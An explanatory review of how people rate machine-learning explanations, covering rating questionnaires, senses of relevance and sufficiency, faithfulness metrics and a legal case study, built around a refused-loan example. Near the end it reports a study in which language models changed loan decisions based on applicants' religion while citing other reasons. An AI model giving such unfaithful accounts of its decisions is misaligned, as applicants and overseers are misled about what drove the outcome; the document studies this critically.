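# How expert and novice raters judge explanations of machine-learning decisions, and what their ratings measure

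## Explanations, raters and the questions put to them

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science concerned with showing people why a machine-learning model reached a decision. The model is often a classifier, a program that uses patterns in past cases to sort each new case into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Many classifiers combine so many numbers in so many steps that nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading the program. Researchers therefore build a second method that produces an explanation, which is something shorter that people are shown as the reason for the decision.

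Explanations are meant for people, so researchers often test them by asking people whether they are clear, relevant, sufficient or correct. Researchers then treat a high score as evidence for the method that produced the explanations. But a rater may say yes because the text is easy to read or because the decision looked right anyway, and then the score measures something other than the explanation's quality.

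### One refused loan

Suppose an applicant who earns €22,000 a year and already owes €15,000 asks a bank for a loan. The bank rejects the application based on its model's output, and gives low income and high debt as the explanation.

Those two reasons can reach the applicant in different forms. The bank might show her the application with the income and debt fields highlighted, or it might give her generated text that reads, "Your income is too low for the debt you already carry." When the input is text, words are highlighted instead of fields. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that flags fake product reviews, compared a review with coloured words to generated text that listed red flags, such as a reviewer claiming in one line to have bought a gift for a daughter and in another to have bought the same gift for a son.

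The bank might instead point to similar past cases, saying that 31 of the 40 earlier borrowers most like this one failed to repay. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, show that this kind of explanation can seem to contradict the prediction, using a system that predicted whether offenders would reoffend. The system rated one person "likely to reoffend", but the explanation was that two of the eight matching people in the training data had reoffended.

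Other explanations describe how the model would have responded to a different input. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the decision, for instance that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been €30,000. A semi-factual explanation describes a change that would have made no difference, such as the model refusing the loan even if the applicant had earned €3,000 more.

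All of these are local explanations, which give the reason for one decision. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour, perhaps with a chart of how the chance of approval rises with income across all applicants. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) draws this distinction and uses a rejected loan application as its example of a local explanation.

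An explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what produced the model's decision. If the bank's model rejected the applicant because of her postcode, then "low income and high debt" is unfaithful, even though both facts are true of her. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Most people would accept low income and high debt as grounds for refusing a loan, so this explanation is plausible whether or not the model used either fact.

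*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes a case in which developers train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, then attach it to a model. The generator produces convincing reasons, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing even when the decision it explains is wrong.

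### What happens in a rating study

Few papers on explainable AI include studies with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability. Of these, 253 mentioned human testing in their titles or abstracts, and only 128 (0.7%) included a human study. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a user study mentioned only in the body of a paper. Nauta and colleagues, whom Suh and colleagues cite, surveyed 300 conference papers and put the share at about one in five.

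Participants may be domain experts, who know the subject of the decision (for the loan, credit officers). They may be machine-learning experts, who know how such models work but perhaps nothing about lending. Or they may be novices, often recruited from sites such as Prolific, which offer paid online tasks. For *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) paid Prolific participants six euros for about half an hour. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies, which had between 3 and 680 participants each and an average of 95; 81 of the studies had fewer than 100. Only 34 reported what the participants knew about AI, and 57 reported what they knew about the subject. Suh and colleagues also found gaps in reporting. Thirteen of their 128 papers didn't give the number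 of participants, and some relied on two or three domain experts.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) describes a procedure close to the loan case. Prolific participants first learned what a counterfactual is from an example about credit risk. Each then received 12 explanations in the form of tables, which showed the original and changed inputs side by side and highlighted the differences. They rated whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying on a four-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", or answered "I don't know".

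Other studies have raters compare explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 people ranked 120 explanations of fact-checking verdicts, three for each claim, on criteria such as helpfulness and coverage. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) had 15 people pick the more useful of two semi-factuals about a loan decision. The researchers had tuned one to score well on their automatic measures and the other to score badly. When the loan was refused, participants chose the high-scoring one 81% of the time.

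The simplest format is a single yes/no question. Suh and colleagues report that many of the papers they read asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or had people choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative. Sometimes the alternative contained grammatical errors, so a preference for the new method was weak evidence of its quality.

Researchers report yes/no answers as a percentage and choices as a share, and they average graded answers, as Newen and colleagues did across the items of their questionnaires. Before that, they usually exclude careless participants; the fake-review study, for example, dropped 26 of 192 for failing attention checks. If eight of ten raters say that the loan explanation is sufficient, the result is 80%, but working out how much ten answers can establish takes a separate calculation. The percentage also combines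 different reasons for saying yes. A rater who says yes because she would have refused the loan herself counts the same as one who says yes after thinking hard about what the applicant needs to know.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

In an application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do their real work, or a shortened version of it, with the explanations available. For example, credit officers might review a batch of refusals with and without explanations while researchers count the wrong refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people, since a machine's explanation may help, but less than a colleague's note would.

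A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that lay people can do, so it costs less and can recruit from a larger pool of people. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. Or they might see a loan application and an explanation, then predict the model's decision or say what would have to change for the model to approve it.

A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal property, such as how few factors an explanation cites, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once human studies have shown that the property matters, but they also accept it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

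Raters can be right or wrong when they predict the model's decision or find a change that reverses it, but there is no right answer when they choose the better explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe that choice as a basic, quantified test of face validity, meaning that it measures whether the explanation looks good to people. Most rating questions measure the same thing, even when the raters are experts. A credit officer who rates the loan explanation "sufficient" draws on real expertise, but she has not used the explanation to review a loan, so her rating cannot replace the application-grounded test.

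### The Goodness Checklist and the Satisfaction Scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, contains two questionnaires that other researchers can use. The Explanation Goodness Checklist has seven yes/no items. Hoffman and colleagues meant it for researchers or domain experts who had no part in building the system and who judge an explanation in advance, outside any particular use. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight items, each with five answers ranging from "I disagree strongly" to "I agree strongly". It is for users who have already worked with the system, and it measures how well they feel they understand it.

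Side by side, with "the tool" for whatever system is under study, the items look like this:

| Subject | Goodness Checklist (yes or no) | Satisfaction Scale (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | helps me understand how the tool works | from it, I understand how the tool works |
| Satisfaction | is satisfying | is satisfying |
| Detail | is sufficiently detailed | has sufficient detail |
| Completeness | is sufficiently complete | seems complete |
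| Use | helps me know how to use the tool | tells me how to use it |
| Goals | (no item) | is useful to my goals |
| Accuracy | lets me know how accurate or reliable the tool is | shows me how accurate the tool is |
| Trust | lets me know how trustworthy the tool is | lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to |

Apart from the item on goals, the two instruments contain the same questions. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), calls them "very similar" and says they differ in how researchers apply them. (That version also cuts the trust item from the Satisfaction Scale and replaces "understand" with "know", so scores from the two versions are not quite comparable.) According to Dodge and Burnett, a satisfaction rating must come from someone who has done a task, after the task is over, while a goodness rating has neither requirement. *How to Measure Human-AI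 Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes the difference as one between analysis by researchers and testing with the people who consume explanations.

The checklist's wording fits this division badly. According to its instructions, the checklist covers properties of explanations, but two of its seven items begin with some form of "helps me" and two more with "lets me know". Whether an explanation helps a rater depends on what the rater already knew. A machine-learning researcher who ticks the first item for the loan explanation must either report her own understanding, which is not the applicant's, or guess at someone else's.

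Both instruments also suit local explanations poorly, because their items are about how the tool works in general. "Low income and high debt" does not explain how to use the bank's model or how often it is wrong, so a strict judge would answer no to at least the items on use, accuracy and trustworthiness, even if the explanation were a perfect account of this one refusal. Neither instrument has an item on whether the explanation correctly accounts for the decision, and the word "accurate" in both refers to the tool.

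Dodge and Burnett still see a good reason to keep judgments of goodness separate. Participants in one of their group's laboratory studies saw 14 of an AI system's decisions in two hours, whereas a researcher can generate explanations for a whole test set and examine how they vary. Doing so showed them that their similar-cases method sometimes produced explanations that refuted the prediction. A user who sees only a handful of explanations might never encounter one of these. They concede that there is not yet a way to measure how much a given design change improves or reduces goodness.

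Researchers do not always respect the division. The counterfactual study above measured satisfaction after participants had read tables, with no system to use. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) followed the intended order. Their participants, 10 novices and 10 machine-learning experts, trained models and produced three kinds of explanation in a graphical tool before filling in the Satisfaction Scale. Both studies produced satisfaction scores, but only the second study's scores concern explanations that people had tried to use. For the checklist, Johs (2024), in *A qualitative investigation of explanation goodness in a biomedical AI system*, had biomedical researchers think aloud while completing the items, which at least shows how they interpreted each question.

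### How far the two instruments have passed tests of their own

Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each of nine draft items for the Satisfaction Scale was essential, useful or unnecessary. On a range from −1 to +1, agreement that the items belonged averaged 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. Hoffman and colleagues dropped an item asking whether the explanation contained irrelevant details, which many people found confusing. It was the only item where agreement counted against the explanation, so a person who tends to agree with questionnaires will now give any explanation a good score.

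Hoffman and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for reliability, but do not say whose answers they used to calculate it. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a questionnaire's items vary together. For *k* items it equals *k*/(*k* − 1) multiplied by one minus the ratio of the summed item variances to the variance of the total score, and researchers commonly accept values above 0.7. Abarca and colleagues obtained 0.74 from their 20 participants. Both values are acceptable, but alpha would also be high if all eight items reflected the same general liking for the system.

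The test that bears most directly on quality had eight raters, all students or junior researchers at the institute where some of the authors worked. They rated good and deliberately bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone navigation. None explained a machine-learning decision about a particular case. Including bad explanations was a sound idea and unusual for its time. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier work, found no study that used manifestly deficient explanations as a control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00. But the printed scale has eight items worth at most five points each, for a maximum of 40, so the raters presumably used a longer version. The reported test statistic, F = 0.455, also doesn't match the reported p-value of under 0.08. An F of 4.55 would match, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. Hoffman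 and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but eight raters and a result they themselves call marginal are weak support for that conclusion.

There is less evidence about the Goodness Checklist. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, the instrument's page on a toolkit website, says there has been some evaluation of the checklist's validity and lists the need for reliability data as a limitation. Since the checklist is for independent judges, the most useful figure would be how often two judges tick the same boxes for the same explanation.

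## Relevance and sufficiency

The words "relevant" and "sufficient" each have several meanings, and an explanation can be relevant or sufficient in one sense but not another. Unless the question specifies which sense is meant, two raters who give the same answer may have judged different things.

### Four senses of relevance

In one version of the earlier loan case, the bank's model refused the applicant because of her postcode. It would have refused her at any ordinary income, but the bank tells her that her income is too low.

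Suppose a model refuses a loan and the explanation cites the applicant's income, which did not affect the model's output. A rater who calls this explanation relevant is right in only two of the word's four senses. The explanation is on topic, because income is part of the application and matters to lending. It also gives a good reason for the decision, one that a credit officer could defend to a colleague. But it does not identify what caused the output, and it does not help the applicant, who might work longer hours for a year, reapply and be refused again.

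If a model refuses an applicant a loan because of her postcode, the postcode caused the output, but it is a poor reason to refuse anybody a loan. Knowing about it is useful to her if she plans to file a complaint, but less useful if she wants to change the decision by moving house, which she can't easily do.

Anyone who reads a loan application can tell whether an explanation of the decision is on topic, and a credit officer can tell a good reason from a bad one. Only the applicant knows what she wants to do with the explanation. Even an expert rater cannot tell from reading whether income caused the model's output, because finding out requires changing the income and running the model again.

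US law on refused loans is mostly about causes. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires, in its official interpretation of the rule, that these reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bank's statement about low income would break this rule, even though it sounds sensible. The CFPB also considers usefulness, advising that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her.

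The biggest true cause of a decision is not always the most useful one to know. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in these notices. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference between their scores among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares. When two factors have an effect only in combination, each is assigned half of that effect.

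In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The explanation procedure splits the 4 points equally between the two combined factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Correcting either of the combined factors would remove all 4 points, which is more than correcting either listed factor would remove. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

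Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that notices should simply list the factors that would help an applicant most if corrected alone. A model may apply a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so this method would give both a score of zero, even though together they caused the denial.

### How studies have asked about relevance

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) report that most earlier studies combined several judgments in a single rating of "informativeness". They found this rating too coarse to show what was wrong with an explanation, so they split it into three questions: whether the explanation provides facts or reasoning that the question and answer don't already contain, whether the new information is relevant to justifying the answer, and whether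 the amount of information is too little, enough or too much.

The raters were paid online crowdworkers. They judged explanations written by people and by the language model GPT-3 for two tasks, answering common-sense questions and deciding whether one sentence followed from another. For the common-sense questions, raters were asked about relevance only if they had found something new in the explanation, and about amount only if they had found the new information relevant. This order screens out empty explanations such as "We refused your loan because your application did not qualify", which is on topic and hard to dispute but contains nothing new.

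Wiegreffe and colleagues deliberately let raters decide what "relevance" meant, citing work in psychology that considers an explanation good to the extent that people find it satisfying. This is reasonable for a study of what people like, but it makes a rater's "yes" harder to interpret. The phrase "relevant to justifying the answer" does point towards one meaning, a good reason for the decision, and raters also had instructions to treat the answer as correct even if they disagreed with it.

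Their data also show that such ratings have little to do with what causes a model's answers. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answers and asked it only to explain them. When GPT-3 answered the common-sense questions itself, it was right just 51% of the time, so many of its explanations justified answers it would not have given. On a scale from −1 to 1, raters gave those explanations an average of 0.3 for relevance, against 0.7 for the rest. For the sentence pairs, explanations of answers GPT-3 would not have given scored higher, at 0.1 against −0.2 for the rest.

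The crowdworkers also rated whether each explanation was acceptable overall. This rating had a rank correlation of 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with relevance, 0.16 with the amount of information and only 0.05 with whether there was any new information. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two ratings put the explanations in the same order, and 0 means that they were unrelated.) The comparison is rough because raters skipped some questions, but overall acceptability was at least as strongly correlated with grammar as with relevance.

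*COPA-SSE* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of 9,747 explanations, written by crowdworkers, of the answers to 1,500 questions about everyday causes and effects. Five other crowdworkers gave each explanation up to five stars, with instructions to reward relevant and detailed statements and to mark down uninformative or nonsensical ones. A low rating could therefore mean that an explanation was off topic, too thin or nonsensical. Brassard and colleagues recommend against using the stars to measure any single characteristic, such as relevance or thoroughness, because they had not defined the ratings that way.

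The researchers also noticed that raters gave few stars to detailed statements that were on topic but didn't explain the answer. For example, one question asked what happened after the rain subsided, and the answer was that the speaker went for a walk. The explanation "The rain has a fresh smell" is about rain, but it doesn't explain the walk. When the researchers later merged the explanations into diagrams of linked concepts, they used the star ratings to weight the links. They suggested that readers could think of these weights as importance or relevance, even though a statement could be relevant to the topic and still get few stars.

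In *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied explanations made up of short facts leading from a school science question to its answer. Three domain experts, science teachers with 8 to 20 years of experience each, spent several months rating individual facts on a defined scale of core, important, extra detail or irrelevant. For a question about how burning fossil fuels leads to acid rain, the fact that sulfur dioxide emissions cause acid rain was core, the fact that coal is a fossil fuel was extra detail, and the fact that the air contains carbon dioxide was irrelevant.

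Rating all of the roughly 9,000 facts for each of the 4,400 questions would have required about 40 million judgments. Two language models therefore shortlisted about 29 facts per question, and two teachers rated each of these, for a total of 126,000 rated facts. Each question already had a reference explanation, averaging six facts. The teachers considered 98.5% of the reference facts relevant, but they also found 80,600 relevant facts missing from the reference explanations, or about 18 per question.

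Some of this abundance arises because Jansen and colleagues averaged the two teachers' scores and rounded up, so a fact counted as relevant even if one teacher rated it irrelevant and the other rated it extra detail. Still, 43,600 of the additional facts had a combined rating of important or core. A question can have many good explanations, so a method whose explanation differs from the reference has not necessarily chosen irrelevant facts.

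The teachers reported that it was hard to judge whether a fact was relevant without seeing what else the explanation would contain. Similarly, in the loan case, the applicant's job change in March means little by itself, but it matters a great deal if the bank requires a year with the same employer.

### Three senses of sufficiency

An explanation may contain enough information for the model to reproduce its output, for a reader to reach the same conclusion, or for the person who asked to be satisfied.

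Suppose the bank highlights the income and debt fields in the application. If the model still refuses the loan when given only those two fields, they are sufficient to produce its decision. They may not be sufficient for a credit officer, who would also want to know how much the applicant asked to borrow and whether she has repaid earlier loans. The applicant may be satisfied with the two figures, or may want to know how far she was from approval.

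A loan applicant's postcode could be sufficient for the model to refuse her, though no competent credit officer would refuse a loan based on that alone.

In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge a language model's explanations of its answers to questions about a passage of text. Raters judged an explanation sufficient if it gave a reader enough information to answer the question without the passage. Under the guidelines, an explanation could be sufficient even if it contained inaccuracies, and raters judged separately whether it represented the passage accurately. For general reading questions, explanations made of sentences quoted from the passage were most often accurate but also most often lacked information.

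In a second study by Malaviya and colleagues, people said they most valued quotations from the source and depth of reasoning in an explanation. A reader who wants depth may therefore be dissatisfied even with an explanation that contains everything needed to reach the answer.

*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) tests readers' performance instead of their opinions. People saw parts of a film review and predicted whether a model had classified it as positive or negative. Those who saw only the 10% of the text picked out by a passage-selecting model were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw randomly chosen text. The benefit of showing more text levelled off at around 40% of the review. A developer who keeps an explanation as short as the model allows may therefore give readers too little text.

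Raters can also judge that an explanation contains too much information. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked crowdworkers about the amount of information in each explanation, and the crowdworkers seldom chose "too much information" except for one set. The people who wrote that set had explained why the correct answer was right and why each of the other options was wrong. But the researchers had hidden the other options from the raters, so the parts about those options must have looked pointless. The researchers acknowledge that this may have biased the ratings against the set. Raters who could see all the options might have found the same explanations the right length.

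Jansen and colleagues called sufficiency "completeness". An explanation was complete if its facts formed a chain of reasoning from question to answer without significant gaps. They used explanations that three systems had produced for 50 questions, with about eight facts in each explanation. One of the researchers, who had expertise in the subject, judged each explanation complete or incomplete, and one of the teachers then did the same as a check. The two agreed 89% of the time.

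| System | Facts judged relevant | Explanations judged complete | Complete by the automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks facts and keeps the top eight | 93% | 72% | 36% |
| Generates the facts as text | 82% | 44% | 10% |
| Fills in prepared patterns of reasoning | 79% | 44% | 21% |

The second and third systems produced mostly relevant facts, but more than half of their explanations had a gap, so rating the relevance of each part cannot replace judging the explanation as a whole.

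The automatic check counted an explanation as complete only if it contained every important fact in the reference explanation, so it rejected many that justified the answer using different facts. One question asked what generates waves that can travel through a vacuum, and the answer was a light bulb. The human judge accepted the third system's explanation, which had only half of the highly rated reference facts but included the fact that electromagnetic waves can travel through a vacuum.

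### The formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Sufficiency for the model needs no raters. In the version by Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, the formula is:

Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|R))

Here x is the full input, ŷ is the model's decision on that input, and R is the part of the input that the explanation highlights. The term p(ŷ|x) is the probability that the model assigns to its decision when it receives everything, and p(ŷ|R) is the probability when it receives only the highlighted part. If the probability doesn't fall, sufficiency is 1. (An older version of the measure reports the fall itself, so a low number is good. Readers have to check which version a paper uses.)

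A companion measure, comprehensiveness, tests whether the model needed the highlighted part. It removes that part and measures how far the probability falls when the model receives the rest of the input, written x∖R:

Comp(R) = max(0, p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|x∖R))

Both scores depend on what the model does with no information at all. Carton and colleagues give the example of a classifier that looks for personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. It answers "no attack" by default, even for a blank comment. For a harmless comment, people had highlighted nothing, since there was no attack to highlight, and this empty explanation received a sufficiency of 0.97. To correct for this, Carton and colleagues normalise both scores, using the sufficiency of an empty input, Suff(0), as the baseline:

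NormSuff(R) = (Suff(R) − Suff(0)) / (1 − Suff(0))

NormComp(R) = Comp(R) / (1 − Suff(0))

They then limit the results to the range from 0 to 1. An explanation that does no better than a blank page now has a normalised sufficiency of 0.

For a small example, suppose that the loan application has four fields: income, debt, postcode and guarantor. Having a guarantor makes the model more lenient about low income and high debt, but not about the postcode. It gives these probabilities of refusal:

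| Fields the model receives | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.90 |
| None | 0.60 |
| Income and debt only | 0.80 |
| All except income and debt | 0.75 |
| Postcode only | 0.75 |
| All except postcode | 0.65 |

An explanation that highlights income and debt has a sufficiency of 1 − (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.90. The blank application already scores 1 − (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.70, so normalised sufficiency is (0.90 − 0.70) / 0.30, or 0.67. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, which normalises to 0.50.

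The same steps give the postcode a normalised sufficiency of 0.50 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.83. Whether income and debt or the postcode makes the better explanation therefore depends on the measure.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible and argue that neither measure is faulty. Readers can take a highlighted passage to mean that it was enough for the decision or that the decision depended on it, and each measure tests one of these claims. Which claim matters depends on the purpose of the explanation, so a developer who reports only the more favorable score is choosing between them without justifying the choice.

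High scores don't guarantee relevance either. Carton and colleagues point out that an explanation that highlights the entire text scores perfectly on both measures, even if much of the text has no bearing on the decision. They suggest deleting highlighted words at random and measuring how quickly the scores fall. If sufficiency falls slowly, many of the words were irrelevant or redundant.

Passages that people consider good explanations do not necessarily score well on sufficiency either. Carton and colleagues tested human-chosen passages from six datasets and found that sufficiency was often lower for RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four models, than for much simpler ones. In one example, the model had to decide whether the statement that a man is lying on a couch contradicts the statement that he is sitting on it. People had highlighted only "sits" and "laying", which are enough for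 a human reader, but their sufficiency for the model was 0.002.

The sufficiency score also partly reflects the text outside the explanation. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that this text can interfere with the highlighted information, and that highly informative passages were not likely to help a model classify the case correctly. A high score is thus evidence that the model remains confident in its output, which may be wrong.

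### Ten human-rights cases

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, evaluated the same explanation methods with both the formulas and expert judgment. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.77. They then used two methods to highlight the passages behind the classifier's predictions.

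One method, MaRC, searches for a short set of passages, made up of connected words, that preserves the model's prediction and whose removal weakens it. The other, ISR, scores the importance of words with several existing techniques and selects among the results separately for each case. Namazov and colleagues set ISR to produce several passages per case, each at least five tokens (words or parts of words) long.

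| Source of passages | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Random scoring | 0.25 | 0.45 |

MaRC scored best of all the methods tested on both measures, but this result is less impressive because MaRC searches for passages with exactly the properties that raise scores on them. When the classifier had to predict outcomes from the passages alone, its F1 score was 0.58 with MaRC's passages and 0.60 with ISR's, not far above the 0.51 with random passages.

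For the human part of the study, the researchers chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five concerning the right to a fair trial and five the right to respect for private and family life. A legal expert, Expert A, read the facts of each case and selected the passages that supported the outcome. Expert A knew which right the state had violated but not the Court's reasoning. Each case then had three sets of passages, one each from MaRC, ISR and Expert A.

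A second legal expert, Expert B, judged all 30 sets. Expert B saw only the passages and answered two yes/no questions: did the passages, taken together, support the existence of a violation, and were they sufficient, without more information, to conclude that one had occurred? Neither expert knew the cases beforehand.

The guidelines defined support and sufficiency separately. When judging support, Expert B was to ignore whether any information was missing. To be sufficient, the passages had to contain "more or less all the necessary information". Four legal experts had worked out these definitions over twelve pilot cases, because they found little in earlier work on how to evaluate legal explanations.

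MaRC's passages failed both tests in seven of the ten cases and ISR's in nine, so in most cases the passages were not even weak evidence for the outcome.

The main reason was that Expert B often could not make sense of the fragments. Many were snippets such as nouns without verbs, clauses without subjects, and stray dates or paragraph numbers. Some stopped just before the words that would have made them meaningful. For *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about a Moscow flat, Expert B's comment on ISR's 25 fragments began "Random words". The fragments included "gift . b . annulment" and "the neighbours . 11 . on 5".

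Expert A selected whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted parts of them, which preserved the order of events. That order is especially important in fair-trial cases, where the complaint may be about how long the proceedings took. Expert A's selections totaled 3,959 tokens and MaRC's 5,183, but Namazov and colleagues describe Expert A's as far more sufficient, so total length alone doesn't explain the failures. Expert A's individual passages were longer, however, averaging about 44 tokens compared with 31 for MaRC.

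MaRC's 0.61 is consistent with its seven failures because the formula measures whether the passages are enough for the classifier, while Expert B judged whether they are enough for a lawyer. A classifier can respond to a few words that tend to appear in cases with violations, even if those words make no argument. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021), which introduced ISR, left out human raters on the grounds that their judgments bear only on plausibility.

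Namazov and colleagues go further and conclude that the model's reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts. The ratings alone can't establish this. If a method cuts a sentence in half, the classifier may still have used the whole sentence. The two methods also highlighted different passages for the same predictions, so at least one of them didn't show everything the classifier used.

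The presentation may have influenced the verdicts as well. In the examples the paper reproduces, Expert A's passages have normal capitals and punctuation, while the machine-selected ones are in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation and markers where the software did not recognise a character, so Expert B could probably tell which passages came from a person. Printing all three sets in the same format would have made the comparison fairer, as might extending each machine-selected passage to the end of its sentence.

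With a single judge, it is impossible to separate the quality of the passages from Expert B's strictness. Another lawyer might have required less before inferring a violation. In an earlier round of the study, however, the four legal experts rated individual passages from five other cases and found, by majority vote, that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. The team later dropped this question because single passages conveyed so little, but the result suggests that Expert B was not unusually harsh.

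Ten cases are also too few to rank the methods, since seven failures and nine differ by only two cases. The Court had found a violation in all ten, so the study cannot show whether passages from a case without a violation would have persuaded Expert B that there was one. Namazov and colleagues say they used so few cases because the expert work cost thousands of euros. They also tested whether language models could take over Expert B's task.

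## Correctness: the decision, the stated facts and the account of the model

A rater who calls an explanation correct may mean that the model made the right decision, that the facts in the explanation are true, or that those facts led the model to its decision. Only the last of these concerns faithfulness. An explanation can be correct in any one of these ways and wrong in the others.

### Three refusals with one error each

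Suppose the bank writes to tell the applicant that her income of €22,000 is too low for her debt of €15,000. Each version of the case below has exactly one error.

| What is wrong | What happened | How someone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Both figures are true and led the model to refuse her, but she would have repaid the loan. | Ask credit officers to review her full history |
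| A stated fact | She owes €51,000. The model received that figure and rightly refused her because of her income and debt, but the letter-writing software swapped two digits. | Compare the letter with her records |
| The account of the model | Both figures are true and she would have defaulted, but the model refused her because of her postcode. | Change the postcode and run the model again |

A credit officer who thinks the applicant is a good risk will object to the refusal, and she may catch the false debt figure if she has the records. But she will see nothing wrong in the postcode case, because she would have refused the loan herself for the reasons in the letter. If she is asked only "Is this explanation correct?" and says yes, she has judged the decision and the facts soundly, but researchers could mistake her answer for a finding about the model.

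Something close to the postcode case has happened with real models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on job, loan and university applications and give their reasons. For the loans, software wrote two versions of each of 2,500 invented applications that differed in one detail, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair that differed in religion, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version and approved the other. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. It did not give religion as a reason for either decision.

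One pair like this proves little, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. So Arcuschin and colleagues counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. Random flips would favour the two versions about equally, but the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in a million. Religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The debt ratio may well have mattered too, so the stated reasons were not necessarily false, but they left out a factor that changed the outcome. A rater who saw only one version of an application could not have noticed this omission.

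### The model-swap argument

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, give a short argument that a single score cannot capture both faithfulness and plausibility. Applied to the loan, it goes like this:

1. Model A refuses the applicant because of her income and debt. The explanation cites her income and debt, so it is faithful, and it also convinces the rater.
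2. The bank replaces model A with model B, which refuses her because of her postcode. The bank keeps the old explanation.
3. Plausibility depends on what the rater sees. The rater sees the same application, decision and explanation as before, so the explanation is just as plausible.
4. Faithfulness depends on what produced the decision. That has changed, so the explanation is no longer faithful.
5. Faithfulness can therefore change while plausibility stays the same.

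Schuff and colleagues specify only that the new model has a different decision process. The model must also reach the same decision if the rater is to notice nothing.

A rater who sees only the text has no reason to answer differently after the swap, so "yes, this is correct" is not evidence about which of the two models the bank is using. More convincing explanations might still tend to be more faithful, but researchers would have to test the models to establish that. Schuff and colleagues assume that the explanations are faithful and study only qualities that people can judge without access to the model.

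Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment that comes close to a real swap. They showed high-school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. One group also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates before it answers. Another group saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. Participants then said whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes in 83.0% of responses to V3's arguments and 56.5% of responses to R1's traces.

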